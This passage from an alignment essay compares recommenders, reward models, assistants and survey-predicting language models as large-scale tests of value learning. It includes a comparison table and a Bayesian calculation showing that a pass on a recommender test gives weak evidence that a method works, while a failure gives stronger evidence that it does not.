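The regression in Ahn and colleagues' study suggests that such patterns matter outside shopping too. It learned from other people's answers to the same question, which the language model didn't have, and explained two to three times as much as the model did. This resembles collaborative filtering, although *Aplaud* (2026), which presents a method for predicting survey answers, argues that traditional recommendation techniques don't directly apply to surveys, partly because they ignore what the questions mean. Language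 models seem better at using the meaning of a review or a question, and recommenders at using what similar people did.

### Comparing the candidates

The table sets recommenders beside the three rivals.

| Requirement | Recommenders | Reward models | Assistants with memory | Language models predicting answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Billions of users | Limited by the cost of human judgements | Over a billion weekly users, but few ratings | Thousands of respondents, sometimes far more |
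| Trustworthy measure | Disputed | Human judgements or lists of wishes | Clear only for invented personas | People's own answers, sometimes given twice |
| Range of choices | Items in a catalogue | Any written answer | Whatever people bring up | Any question, including ones about values |
| Trying to infer values | Rarely | Partly | Partly | Rarely; they predict answers |
| Strong optimisation | Yes, for many years | Yes, when used in training | Yes, through the underlying model's training | Little |
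| Open data | Small public sets, closed logs | Public benchmarks | Public benchmarks, closed conversations | Mostly public |

Recommenders operate at the largest scale, and companies have been optimising them for the longest time. But they are weak on the two criteria that matter most for value learning, which are how success is measured and whether the system is trying to infer values. The survey studies have the best measure of success, because researchers can ask the same person twice and calculate how much of their answers could have been predicted. But very little depends on those predictions, so the studies can't show what happens when a powerful system pursues them.

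### Whether the claim still holds

In 2019, recommenders were an easy choice for a large-scale test because the alternatives were mostly toy environments. Assistants now have over a billion weekly users, so recommenders are no longer the only AI systems that learn about people on that scale. Vendrov and Nixon's reasoning partly favours assistants. They argued that language carries more information per second than any other signal a person can give a machine. They also hoped people would be able to tell recommenders about long-term goals such as getting into college, which people now discuss with assistants every day.

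Recommenders still have some advantages over assistants as a test. They record whether a person took up a suggestion, while an assistant often gets no data on what happened next. Outside researchers have re-ranked real feeds for thousands of people and measured the effects. Recommenders may also face more determined attackers, because manipulating a feed can affect what millions of other people see, while manipulating an assistant often affects only one conversation.

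Recommenders are probably still the best large-scale evidence on what happens when companies optimise a behavioural proxy for years. AI assistants now look more promising as a test of whether a machine can infer what someone values, mainly because people tell them about such a wide range of things. They have not yet provided a better test, because their developers also lack a good measure of what users value and keep most conversations private.

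Even the best available test may not be good enough to rely on. Suppose a developer thinks a method for learning values has a 50 per cent chance of working in an advanced AI, and tries it on a recommender first. Say that a method which would work has a 90 per cent chance of passing, and one which would not work has a 60 per cent chance, because a feed never exposes the flaw. After a pass, the chance that the method works is

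(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

If every rival test passed 80 per cent of bad methods, passing one would raise the chance that a method is good to only about 53 per cent. The recommender would then be the best test available, but four in ten of the methods that passed it would still be bad.

A failure would be more informative. With the same numbers, it would lower the chance from 50 to 20 per cent, if the method had a fair trial and the company had not simply wanted something else. Recommenders may therefore be more useful for exposing bad methods than for certifying good ones. Using them this way would also address Vendrov and Nixon's worry about false confidence, which comes from treating a pass as proof that a method works.
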